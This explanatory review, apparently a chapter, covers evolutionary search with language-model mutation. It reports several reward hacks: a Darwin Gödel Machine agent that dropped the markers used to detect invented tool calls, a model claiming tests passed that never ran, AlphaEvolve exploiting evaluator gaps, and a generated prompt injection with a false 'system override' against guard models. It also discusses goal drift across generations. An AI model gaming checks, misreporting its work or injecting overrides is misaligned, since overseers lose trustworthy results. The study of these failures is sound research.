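Some researchers now try to prevent exploits before a run begins. *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) describes checking each component of the simulated robot before using it. The researchers also scored the robots only on their time over food, because a bonus for signalling would have made signalling part of the objective.

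The record probably makes exploits look easier to notice than they are, because nobody can submit a story about an exploit they missed. A flying robot or a 20-metre lens is obviously wrong. The Tsukuba post points out that exploits could also happen in more complex problems where researchers cannot easily see what a solution does.

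## Do language models that write the mutations also exploit the score?

Language models that write the mutations also exploit the score, and random mutation could hardly have produced some of their exploits. GenProg had no information about what a test is for when one of its candidates deleted the file of correct answers. A language model that edits programs, by contrast, has learned from a great deal of writing about tests, and its prompt can explain what the designers want. This information makes it better at writing both legitimate solutions and exploits.

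### What an informed mutation can use

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They contrast its edits with "random character flips", because its language models use the logic of the parent programs and any advice in the prompt. Even brief advice, which random mutation couldn't use, can make a large difference. In one problem, the system had to build the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property, and its first sets were clearly larger than the best known. The researchers then added to the prompt that a certain smaller size was possible, without explaining how to reach it. The search immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known size.

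A language model can also use what it has learned about evaluators, such as how test code counts things or where rounding errors build up. Many exploits need several lines of code that work only together. Random mutation usually has to find these lines one at a time, but a language model can write them all in one edit.

Stating the aim in words might offset this. GenProg judged programs only by its tests, so a program that returned an empty list scored as well as one that sorted the list. A model whose prompt asks for a working sorting program will probably propose one that returns an empty list less often, but the evaluator still ranks the proposals by score.

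### A perfect score without a solution

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents edit their own code. Zhang and colleagues used it to try to fix a fault in the agents. When the input became very long, the agents' language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using any tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had not run them.

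The researchers gave each agent three coding tasks and averaged its scores. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log with no invented tool use, and then up to one more for using real tools in every call to the model. The second point presumably stopped agents from scoring well by not using tools.

To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code wrote special markers into its records whenever it actually used a tool. A model that invented a call tended to imitate the markers also, so a checking function searched for them in the model's own text. The researchers hid this function from the agents during self-modification and told them not to change the markers.

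Two agents stood out over 150 iterations. One scored 1.67 and partly solved the problem. Agents in its lineage first improved the records of tool use, then tried several fixes, such as deleting a claimed tool result when the agent's code determined that no tool had run.

The other agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but its model could still report tool use that had not happened. The agent's new code left out the markers and kept its records in a different format, so the checking function had nothing to detect. The higher score also improved the agent's chance of becoming a parent.

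The edit doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the check. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, as a programmer might when tidying up. The checking function was hidden, so the model may have removed the markers without any information about their purpose, and selection would have rewarded the change either way.

But Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more common when the agents could see the checking function, which suggests that some were not accidents. They give no figures for either condition, so the size of the effect is unknown.

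### Impossible scores in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in a problem's set-up instead of real solutions. The loopholes often came from a check that tested a condition at a limited number of points and made an assumption about the points in between.

In the clearest example, researchers tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover a known mathematical result about networks of dots and links. The result gives the exact minimum number of triangles a very large network can contain when a given share of all possible pairs of dots are linked. Each candidate program returned 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network as a point, with the share of pairs that were linked on the horizontal axis and the share of triples that formed triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and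 measured the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better.

The evaluator's mistake was to join the candidate's networks with straight lines. A network with half its pairs linked can be free of triangles, while in one with two-thirds linked, at least 22.2% of triples must form triangles. Suppose a candidate supplies only those two networks. At 60% linked, the straight line between them passes through 13.3%, but the exact formula gives a minimum of 14.2% there, so the evaluator gave credit for a network that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve found a way to space its networks so that the lines took in as much of this impossible region as possible.

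The researchers noticed the problem because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. They fixed the score using the facts that removing links never creates triangles and that adding links creates them only at a limited rate. From each point, the evaluator now drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and measured the area under all of these lines. In the example above, this gives the candidate 22.2% at 60% linked, and the candidate can lower that figure only by supplying real networks at or near 60%. With the new score, the search converged on the correct curve.

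Every network in the exploit was genuine, and the error was entirely in how the evaluator filled the gaps. The researchers had also made the task harder by not telling AlphaEvolve what problem it was solving. Because the language model had no stated aim to follow, this case provides little evidence about whether stating one would have helped.

Something similar happened in the project's first experiment, where AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, an approach that had worked on related problems.

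The researchers took precautions in some other problems. When AlphaEvolve had to arrange infinitely long cylinders so that they all touched, the evaluator required every contact to fall inside a fixed box, because AlphaEvolve could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel.

The triangle exploit was easy to spot because the answers were already known. In an open problem, a slightly inflated score could look like a discovery until someone checked the construction with a more exact method.

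### When the evaluator is a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which the evolved programs could question other language models. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could buy the function's value at a point, or pay more to ask an "oracle" a simple question. The oracle was a language model that had the formula and instructions not to reveal it.

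Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the oracle repeated the formula in its answer, and the best programs did this as quickly as possible. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the oracle still got many of the harder questions wrong.

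The second game was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. Of the three guards, one always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about the prize behind the first door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

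Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow the rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because it relies on questions of the form "If I asked you whether this is true, would you say yes?", which the cheap models often got wrong. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The model writing the mutations then proposed a prompt injection, which is text designed to override another model's instructions. It wrote, "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning program, which averaged $110, announced a false system override, ordered the guard to answer truthfully and asked directly where the money was.

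This exploit began when the evaluator scored a correct solution too low. Selection then replaced that solution with a program that would fail against guards who followed the rules, because a liar would answer its direct question with a lie. The model had the rules of the puzzle throughout, and the search had already solved it, so ignorance of the aim cannot explain the result. Random changes to a question's text would also be extremely unlikely to produce a convincing false override.

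### What AlphaEvolve's users found

These examples come from researchers who work closely with AlphaEvolve. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The researchers interviewed the mathematicians and analysed their messages and experiment records.

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a written description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function. The language models receive the description. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, which should rule out the most direct attacks, such as rewriting the scoring rule.

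Exploits were still a frequent problem. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. The programs are written in Python, which lets a program define its own type of list, including the code that reports the list's length. Suppose the score is the number of points in a list. A candidate could return ten points in a list that reports its length as 1,000, and an evaluator that used the reported length would give a score of 1,000. The user's evaluation function would be unchanged, but it would rely on code the candidate supplied. An evaluator could block this particular trick by copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them.

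The designers had added a *critique agent*, a language model that examined each experiment before it started. Its prompt contained patterns that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen lead to exploits. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, it identified the common ones effectively, and users found that it helped them notice flaws in their evaluation functions sooner. But exploits it had missed still commonly emerged during the runs. One user said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The search could test thousands of programs against an evaluator and so find flaws missing from the critique agent's prompt.

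The mathematicians adapted by running short trial experiments, checking the results and starting again with a revised score. They relied heavily on pictures of the mathematical objects because the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long.

Even a user with a precise mathematical aim needed a proxy. The user wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. Only a complete solution counted, so the user asked about giving partial credit. The user saw a problem with the obvious choice of rewarding solutions that slice most of the edges, because a 99% solution to this kind of problem can look very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

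The experts in the study had unusually good support, since they could message the system's developers and had no strict limits on computing. They published several papers based on their results, so the system was useful despite frequent exploits. Users with less time to inspect the output might have accepted more of these exploits.

### The cache that threw nothing away

An exploit written by a language model can also be very simple. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs to reduce the memory a language model needs for long prompts. The model stores data about every token in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model's weights. Each program decided which tokens to keep, and its score was how well the model then did on tests of long prompts.

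In one large run, a program was supposed to rank the tokens and return only as many as the memory budget allowed. A mutation removed the short piece of code that truncated the ranked list, so the program returned every token and kept the entire cache uncompressed. It got an artificially high score because the evaluator did not enforce the budget.

A program that secretly kept the full cache could have appeared to beat Poudel and colleagues' best evolved method by about 11 points on one test. Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, scored 95.8 on that test with its full cache. With 88% of the cache discarded, it scored 84.6 using their evolved method and 69.2 using the best older method they compared.

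Poudel and colleagues corrected the evaluator so that it checked the output before giving any score. A program that selected individual tokens now had to return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats and no positions outside the prompt. The evaluator marked any output that broke these rules as invalid, however well the model performed. The published method came from a separate run.

This exploit needed only a small deletion, not knowledge of evaluators. A random mutation could also have made that deletion, and the exploit may have been a simple coding error.

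The study's other failure came from the compression setting used during evolution, not from an exploit. Poudel and colleagues first evolved programs that discarded only 12% of the cache, which saves little memory. Over four versions, the headline score at this setting rose from 76.9 to 85.5. When they tested the fourth version at other settings, it scored about 20 points below existing methods with 25% of the cache discarded, and about 40 points below with 83% discarded.

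The researchers responded by scoring programs at 83% and giving them different information about each token. The redesigned starting program scored about 91.2 at this much harder setting, and evolution raised that to 91.4. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from people changing the score and the starting point. The researchers also started four runs of 500 iterations from the old kind of program at the 83% setting, and none of the runs found the new approach.

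### Did knowing the aim restrain the search?

None of these studies ran the same search with and without a statement of the aim, so their results don't show how much stating the aim helped. The comparison between visible and hidden checking functions comes closest, but it varied what the agents could learn about the score, not whether they were told the aim. The instruction to leave the markers alone did not prevent the Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit, and the rules of the puzzle did not prevent the false override. AlphaEvolve's users described their problems in words and still often encountered exploits.

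In the prompt-evolution experiments by Biddulph and Carroll described earlier, the language model seemed unlikely to suggest exploits until the researchers told it to look for them. An instruction that makes exploits rarer could be valuable in a short search. Suppose 1 edit in 100 would introduce a winning exploit, and a clear statement of the aim cuts this to 1 in 1,000. In a run of 150 edits, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, the chance of at least one exploit falls from 78% to 14%. In a run of 10,000 edits, the chance is above 99.99% in both cases. An AlphaEvolve experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, so even a model that nearly always follows the stated aim may eventually propose an exploit, and selection will then favour it.

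The rates in that example are invented because none of the four studies reports a general rate. Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits frequent but do not count them across the 2,300 experiments. Georgiev and colleagues describe exploits in a handful of problems, and the other two studies each describe a single incident in detail. A rate from one study might not apply to another, since it would depend on the evaluator as well as the model. AlphaEvolve exploited the triangle evaluator when the evaluator used straight lines, then solved the problem after the researchers replaced them.

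## Do gains on the selected score carry over to new tasks?

Gains on the selected score carry over to new tasks in some studies and disappear in others. One reason they can disappear is *overfitting*, where a candidate scores well because it happens to suit the test tasks. This can happen even if the evaluator has no bug to exploit. For example, a coding agent's prompt might include an instruction to check the configuration file first, which helps if eight of the ten test tasks have a fault there but wastes time on most other projects.

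### How a search overfits

Luck is one reason gains on the selected score can fail to carry over to new tasks. Suppose a change to an agent lowers its true score by 2 points, and chance shifts each measurement by a standard deviation of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an average overestimate of about 3 points in those cases, so the 2-point loss looks like a gain of about 1 point. This is a form of regressional Goodhart, and a search that accepts every apparent improvement will keep such changes.

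Rerunning the same tasks would show whether a score was lucky, but not whether the candidate suits only those tasks. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a search for faster programs for graphics chips. The search kept a new program if it did better on a visible set of configurations, and the researchers measured the winner once on a hidden set. Nobody had asked the language models to game the test, but some programs included special code for particular configurations, and others used strategies that suited only the visible set. In the paper's mathematical model, score inflation is proportional to √(k/N), where k is the number of times the search reuses a pool of N test cases. For the same amount of reuse, a pool four times as large halves the inflation.

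Overfitting can happen even without many generations. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents working on a genomics problem could improve a quick proxy score. In one run, the full benchmark score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the proxy score kept improving. Best-of-n selection, which involves no iteration, failed similarly. In one pool of independent solutions, picking the highest proxy score from a larger sample gave a worse benchmark score because it kept selecting the same pathological solution. A second pool had no such solution, and larger samples improved the benchmark score until the gains levelled off.

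Researchers often measure overfitting by dividing their tasks into three sets. They use training tasks to guide the changes, validation tasks to help choose among the resulting candidates, and test tasks to evaluate only the chosen candidate.

### No average gain on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used this design with Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. They used 45 tasks for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. The starting harness gave the model one tool, for running commands. A language model then revised the harness in up to five rounds, using logs and results from earlier attempts.

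The agents solved the following shares of the test tasks, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

With 34 tasks and two runs, one attempt is worth about 1.5 points, so the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini each changed by about one attempt. A test this small could easily miss a real improvement of several points.

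The paper attributes the flat result to severe overfitting, but the search may have found little improvement to begin with. When the researchers evolved and tested harnesses on all 89 tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts passed gave a rate of 79.0%, but five independent attempts with the starting harness reached 82.0%. Most of the apparent benefit of evolution therefore came from having several tries.

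The same researchers got much better results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long, unfamiliar video games whose rules an agent has to work out. Evolving the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agent adapted its harness to each game and was scored on that same game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the gains carry over to new tasks.

### Shortcuts that new tasks share

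Held-out tasks usually come from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so they have the same format. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work on one task from *benchmark-wide* shortcuts, which rely on something all the tasks share.

The main example is OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. Many answers depend on whether a table is in thousands or millions of dollars. In these documents, 95.2% of unit statements come directly before a table. A harness with an instruction to look for units just above the table will therefore also do well on held-out questions, but it could fail on documents where the units are in a footnote.

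To expose such shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues kept the tasks and answers the same but changed how the benchmark presented them. They then compared the evolved harness's gain over the starting harness before and after the change. Comparing gains is fairer than comparing scores, because a new format can make the tasks harder for every harness.

| Benchmark | What changed | Gain before, in points | Gain after, in points |
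|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | Format of the problem descriptions and order of fields in tool output | 8.57 | 3.81 |
| Syn-Ledger (synthetic accounts) | Removal of shortcuts the researchers had planted | 11.70 | 3.04 |
| OfficeQA | Format of search results | 8.16 | −5.10 |

The first two rows are for HarnessEvolve, an existing method, on held-out tasks. The OfficeQA row is for an early harness from the researchers' own method, on the 49 questions used to guide its evolution.

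The SWE-Bench Pro result is weaker than it looks because the test had only 21 tasks with five attempts each. Out of those 105 attempts, the gain fell from nine extra successes to four. Syn-Ledger is better evidence because it had 208 test tasks and known shortcuts, and the 95% confidence interval for the lost gain runs from 2.4 to 14.9 points. Removing the shortcuts also cut the starting harness's score from 81.9% to 15.2%, so the model was apparently relying on them before evolution began.

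A proposed fix, CHASE, adds a second agent that looks for format changes that erase the latest harness's gain. Code checks that each change leaves the tasks and answers the same, and a test on fresh tasks confirms the loss. On OfficeQA, later harnesses were then accepted only if they lost no more than 5 points of their gain under any confirmed change. Every candidate in the second round broke this rule, so the search went back to the starting harness. A candidate in the third round passed with a gain of 4.08 points.

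On SWE-Bench Pro, CHASE kept 10.48 points of an 11.43-point gain after a change of format. This test favoured CHASE, because its search had already selected for harnesses that could withstand the same change. The Syn-Ledger result is more convincing, because CHASE's search never had access to the version without shortcuts. On that version, CHASE scored 38.3% and HarnessEvolve scored 18.3%. But on 76 sealed OfficeQA questions, neither method beat the starting harness by as much as 1.5 points.

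### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

An average can hide tasks that the agent no longer solves. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced sixteen evolved agents by running four evolution methods with two harnesses on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of 97 banking tasks. Each agent attempted every task eight times.

The average success rate rose for eleven of the sixteen agents. But all sixteen solved some tasks that the starting agent had failed eight times, and failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the starting agent had solved. One agent's success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it gained 13 tasks and lost 10.

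Some of this turnover would happen without any evolution. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If researchers gave the same agent two rounds of eight attempts, the task would look gained or lost about half the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for lopsided results, such as 15 tasks gained and 4 lost.

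Some of the improvement carried over to the test tasks, where the success rate rose for ten of the sixteen agents. The average gain across all the agents was about 2.6 points on the banking benchmark's training tasks and 1.1 on its test tasks, and about 2.9 and 2.1 on Terminal-Bench. The test sets were small, with only 27 banking tasks and 20 Terminal-Bench tasks. When the researchers tried the agents on a different benchmark of the same general kind, the success rate rose for only seven of the sixteen.

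Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, asked whether a second round of evolution builds on the first. They optimised an agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, tested it with 10 new ones added, and then optimised it again on all 22. Each optimiser had 200 attempts per round, and the tests allowed two attempts per task. The percentages of successful attempts were as follows, with the results for the new tasks calculated from the other figures:

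| Method | 12 original tasks, round 1 | 10 new tasks, round 1 | All 22 tasks, round 1 | All 22 tasks, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 62.5 | 50 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 35 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 70 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 65 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA, which rewrites the agent's prompt, seems to have overfitted. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and included lessons from named training tasks. Meta Harness edits the code around the model, and its first-round change made the agent better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling badly formed tool calls. These repairs may have carried over well because they are useful for almost any task. But Meta Harness's second round made the agent worse.

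RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve, and it was the only method that did well at every stage. The method belongs to the researchers' own company. On the new tasks it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, one fewer than Meta Harness, so this experiment can't show which of the two transfers better.

### Evolved agents that did better on new tasks

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) found clearer gains with much larger test sets. The evolved programs could call any of nine language models, and the evolutionary search aimed for the highest score within a set cost per problem. The search used 100 data-science coding problems from one benchmark and 66 paper-finding tasks from a scientific literature benchmark, leaving 900 and 267 for testing. Borthwick tested four runs at five stages, from the starting program to the final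 winner, and the held-out score rose at every stage in all four.

The best agents scored 0.873 on coding and 0.501 on paper search, while the best competing entries on the public leaderboards scored 0.849 and 0.433. The search used a fresh random batch of training examples each round and repeatedly instructed the model writing the programs to aim for performance on unseen problems, both of which may have limited overfitting. All the runs included these instructions, so it is unclear how much they helped.

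The cost per problem also rose at every stage, so the later agents had more computation available. Access to more models seems to have mattered less. On paper search, a program limited to the starting program's small model scored 0.493, compared with 0.510 for the winner under the same judge.

These held-out problems came from the same two benchmarks, so shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark could also have raised scores on them. The best paper-search agent begins by guessing the hidden criteria that the benchmark uses to judge relevance. This might help with any literature search, or it might mainly raise scores on this benchmark. Borthwick does not claim that the agents would transfer to other tasks.

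In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced a gain to one part of the harness. Their agent used a 7-billion-parameter model to do simulated household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld. They divided the agent's instructions into four parts: its role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for checking and correcting itself.

Evolving only the self-correction rules raised success on 134 held-out tasks from 64.2% to 76.1% (p = 0.0046). The new rules required the agent to avoid repeating actions that had no effect, to open closed containers before taking things out, and to stop once it had reached the goal. Evolving any other part alone made no significant difference.

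Evolving all four parts with a budget of 64 attempts also failed to help. Each part got 16 attempts, which was too few for the optimiser to accept any change, so the final harness was identical to the starting one. It scored 65.7%, which suggests that results could vary by a point or two with no change in the harness. Spending all 64 attempts on self-correction gave 72.4%, but that gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the optimiser found no self-correction rule worth keeping, even with a concentrated budget. The gain on ALFWorld looks real, but its size is uncertain and it depends on the kind of mistakes the agent makes.

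To test whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to a different benchmark, Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench and ran it on Polyglot, the study's other coding benchmark. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself solved 30.7%, so most of the gain on Polyglot did not depend on selecting for Polyglot scores.

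Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. SWE-bench tests the ability to make changes across a large project. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file, so selection on them may have done little to improve that ability.

The evolved agent overfitted somewhat even within Polyglot. It solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was 24 points on the selection tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark.

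The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the harness evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting harness. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. Both tests used the same benchmark, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to new tasks.

### Why the results differ

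The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Starting agent | Tasks used in the search | New tasks in the test | Change on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution* | Recent models with one tool | 55 | 34 | None on average |
| *Beneath the Surface* | GPT-5.4 in two established harnesses | 69 or 70 | 20 or 27 | Up for 10 of 16 agents |
| *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* | GPT-5.5 with three tools | 12 | 10 | Down 15 points to up 20 |
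| Borthwick | Short program calling one small model | 66 or 100 | 267 or 900 | Up at every stage |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Small model with no added instructions | 30 | 134 | Up 11.9 points for self-correction rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two basic tools | Up to 200 | Polyglot | Up 14.7 points |

The clearest gains came from agents with obvious weaknesses. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent had to overwrite whole files, and the ALFWorld agent kept repeating actions that did nothing. Fixing problems like these helps with many tasks. On Terminal-Bench, recent models could already solve about two-thirds of the tasks with one tool, so there was less for a better harness to fix.

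The amount of searching varied too. The flat Terminal-Bench result came after five rounds, while the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations and Borthwick's runs used roughly 600 to 800 evaluations. More searching can find better changes, but it also allows more overfitting, and none of these studies separates the two effects. Results were mostly gains on the large test sets and mixed on the small ones, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

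Another approach is to vary the training tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each training batch from five benchmarks, so a change has to work in several formats at once. It also tests the result on five benchmarks that the first stage of evolution never used.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create the set, stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a specific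 function name that the problem description never mentioned. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% in its guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that all three of the recent models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the problems or their official fixes from memory. A model that remembers the official fix can pass a test that a correct but different solution would fail.

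The audit did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run. Memory alone cannot explain the rise in that run's SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%, because the starting and evolved agents used the same model. But better editing tools and repeated attempts could make it easier to turn a partly memorised fix into a passing solution, and selection would reward this as much as better problem-solving. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents on Polyglot, which they chose partly because it was less likely to be in the models' training data. The transfer to Polyglot is therefore better evidence of general improvement than the SWE-bench score.

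*HarnessCompass* (2026) evolves a harness on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems and tests it on the other 450, a much larger test set than most. Those 450 problems are new to the search, but the language model may have seen some of their solutions during its own training. The same problem affects other studies that divide this benchmark into training and test tasks.

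## Do intended goals survive over many generations?

The transfer tests measured whether evolved agents keep their skills on new tasks. A lineage can also lose a behaviour its designers wanted, such as asking before deleting a user's files. Even if each version differs only slightly from its parent, the differences can add up over hundreds of generations.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) listed several approaches to AI that he thought could wipe out humanity. One was a self-modifying system that "does not maintain an invariant optimization target", meaning that the goal it pursues can change when it modifies itself. His example was directed evolution.

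In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that evolutionary programming was unsuitable for safe self-improvement, which he thought had to preserve the target exactly through every cycle. Evolutionary programming produces code that usually does what its designers asked under the conditions they tested, but the code may also do something else.

The argument has four premises:

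1. The AI improves itself over many rounds, and each version produces the next.
2. Evolution keeps a version because it did well on tests, not because anyone has proved that its goal is unchanged.
3. Tests cover only some situations, so a version with a changed goal can pass them.
4. Later versions will be too powerful for people to correct.

The first two premises describe the Darwin Gödel Machine well, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately replaced a proof with a benchmark. The third is hard to dispute. The fourth is not true of the evolved agents in these studies, which researchers can simply delete, so the argument applies mainly to much more capable systems. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that evolution does not guarantee that a goal will survive, and they leave open how often goals change.

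### Three replies

A fixed fitness function could itself keep goals from drifting, because it tests every generation against the same standard. *counting arguments and ai*, an essay on evolution and AI, argues that mutations add noise and selection removes it. But selection removes only the noise that affects the score. If no test involves deleting files, an agent that has stopped asking permission before deleting them scores the same as one that still asks. Designers also have to replace tests that agents have mastered, so the fitness function does not stay fixed.

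Another reply is that nobody can prove that gradient descent gave a large model the intended goal either, or that the next round of training will preserve it. Yudkowsky might well agree, because his 2004 list also includes finding a few designs that work, without necessarily understanding why, and combining them. His argument is therefore a reason to distrust any method that relies on tests alone, but it gives little reason to prefer gradient descent to selection.

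The third reply is that an agent with a goal has a reason to keep it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would generally try to preserve their goals. For example, an agent that wants to protect files would expect a successor with the same goal to protect more of them than one with a different goal. But to preserve its goal, the agent needs some control over its successors and a way to check what they will do, and random mutation provides neither. An agent that has already acquired the wrong goal also has just as much reason to preserve it.

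### A habit that 1% of copies lose

How long a wanted trait lasts depends mostly on how it affects the score. Suppose every agent in a population initially asks before deleting files. In each generation, careless edits remove this habit from 1% of the copies of agents that have it, and no copy regains it.

If the habit doesn't affect the score and a lineage has a 1% chance of losing it in each generation, about 37% of lineages (0.99¹⁰⁰) still have it after 100 generations. Half have lost it after 69 generations, and only 5% still have it after 300. The result varies more in a small population, because all the survivors may descend from one recent ancestor, and then nearly all of them have the habit or nearly none do.

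Now suppose that losing the habit costs an agent 10% of its offspring, perhaps because some tests penalise unwanted deletions. If q is the share of agents without the habit, the share with it in the next generation is

0.99 × (1 − q) / (1 − 0.1q)

This equals the current share, 1 − q, when 1 − 0.1q = 0.99, so the share without the habit settles at 10%. In general, the share without a trait settles at the rate of loss divided by the cost of losing the trait. If the cost were 2%, half the population would lack the habit. At 1% or less, selection would be too weak to maintain the habit, and it would eventually disappear.

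Asking permission takes time, so a score that rewards speed might give agents without the habit 10% more offspring. If these agents start at 1% of the population, their ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. They make up half the population after about 48 generations, counting only descendants of the original 1%. If each copy of an agent with the habit also has a 1% chance of losing it, they reach half after about 23 generations.

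These calculations assume that mutation can remove the habit but never restore it. A language model that writes the edits might also restore it, especially if its prompt describes the habit. If 4% of the copies of agents without the habit regained it, and the score still ignored it, about 80% of the population would have it in the long run. An editor that knows the aim could therefore do a great deal to preserve the habit when the score ignores it, though this would be harder if the score rewarded losing it.

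### When copying errors overwhelm selection

A goal may depend on many parts of a program, all of which have to survive copying. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a limit on how much information selection can maintain, now called the *error threshold*. In its simplest form, an intact design persists only if

advantage × chance of an accurate copy > 1

where the advantage is how many offspring it leaves for each one left by a damaged version.

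If a behaviour depends on 1,000 parts and copying damages each with a probability of 0.2%, only 13.5% of copies are intact. Even if intact agents leave twice as many offspring as damaged ones, the design disappears, because 2 × 0.135 is 0.27, which is below 1. Intact agents would need to leave about 7.4 times as many offspring for the design to persist. With an advantage of 2, selection can maintain at most 346 parts, and with an advantage of 1.1, only 47. A complicated goal that has little effect on the score is therefore hard to maintain.

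Unlike organisms, programs can be copied exactly, so a behaviour that later generations lose can be restored from an old version. Elitism copies the best candidates unchanged into the next generation, and an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's keeps the ancestors. But designers have to notice that a behaviour is gone before they can restore it.

Selection can reduce the loss of intended goals through edits by favouring designs that edits are less likely to ruin, an effect called "survival of the flattest". Suppose two designs score equally well, but edits ruin 5% of the copies of one and 1% of the copies of the other, and ruined copies leave no offspring. The design with the 1% rate would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 111 generations. The effect protects a goal only if losing that goal ruins the design's score.

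### Models of goals under selection

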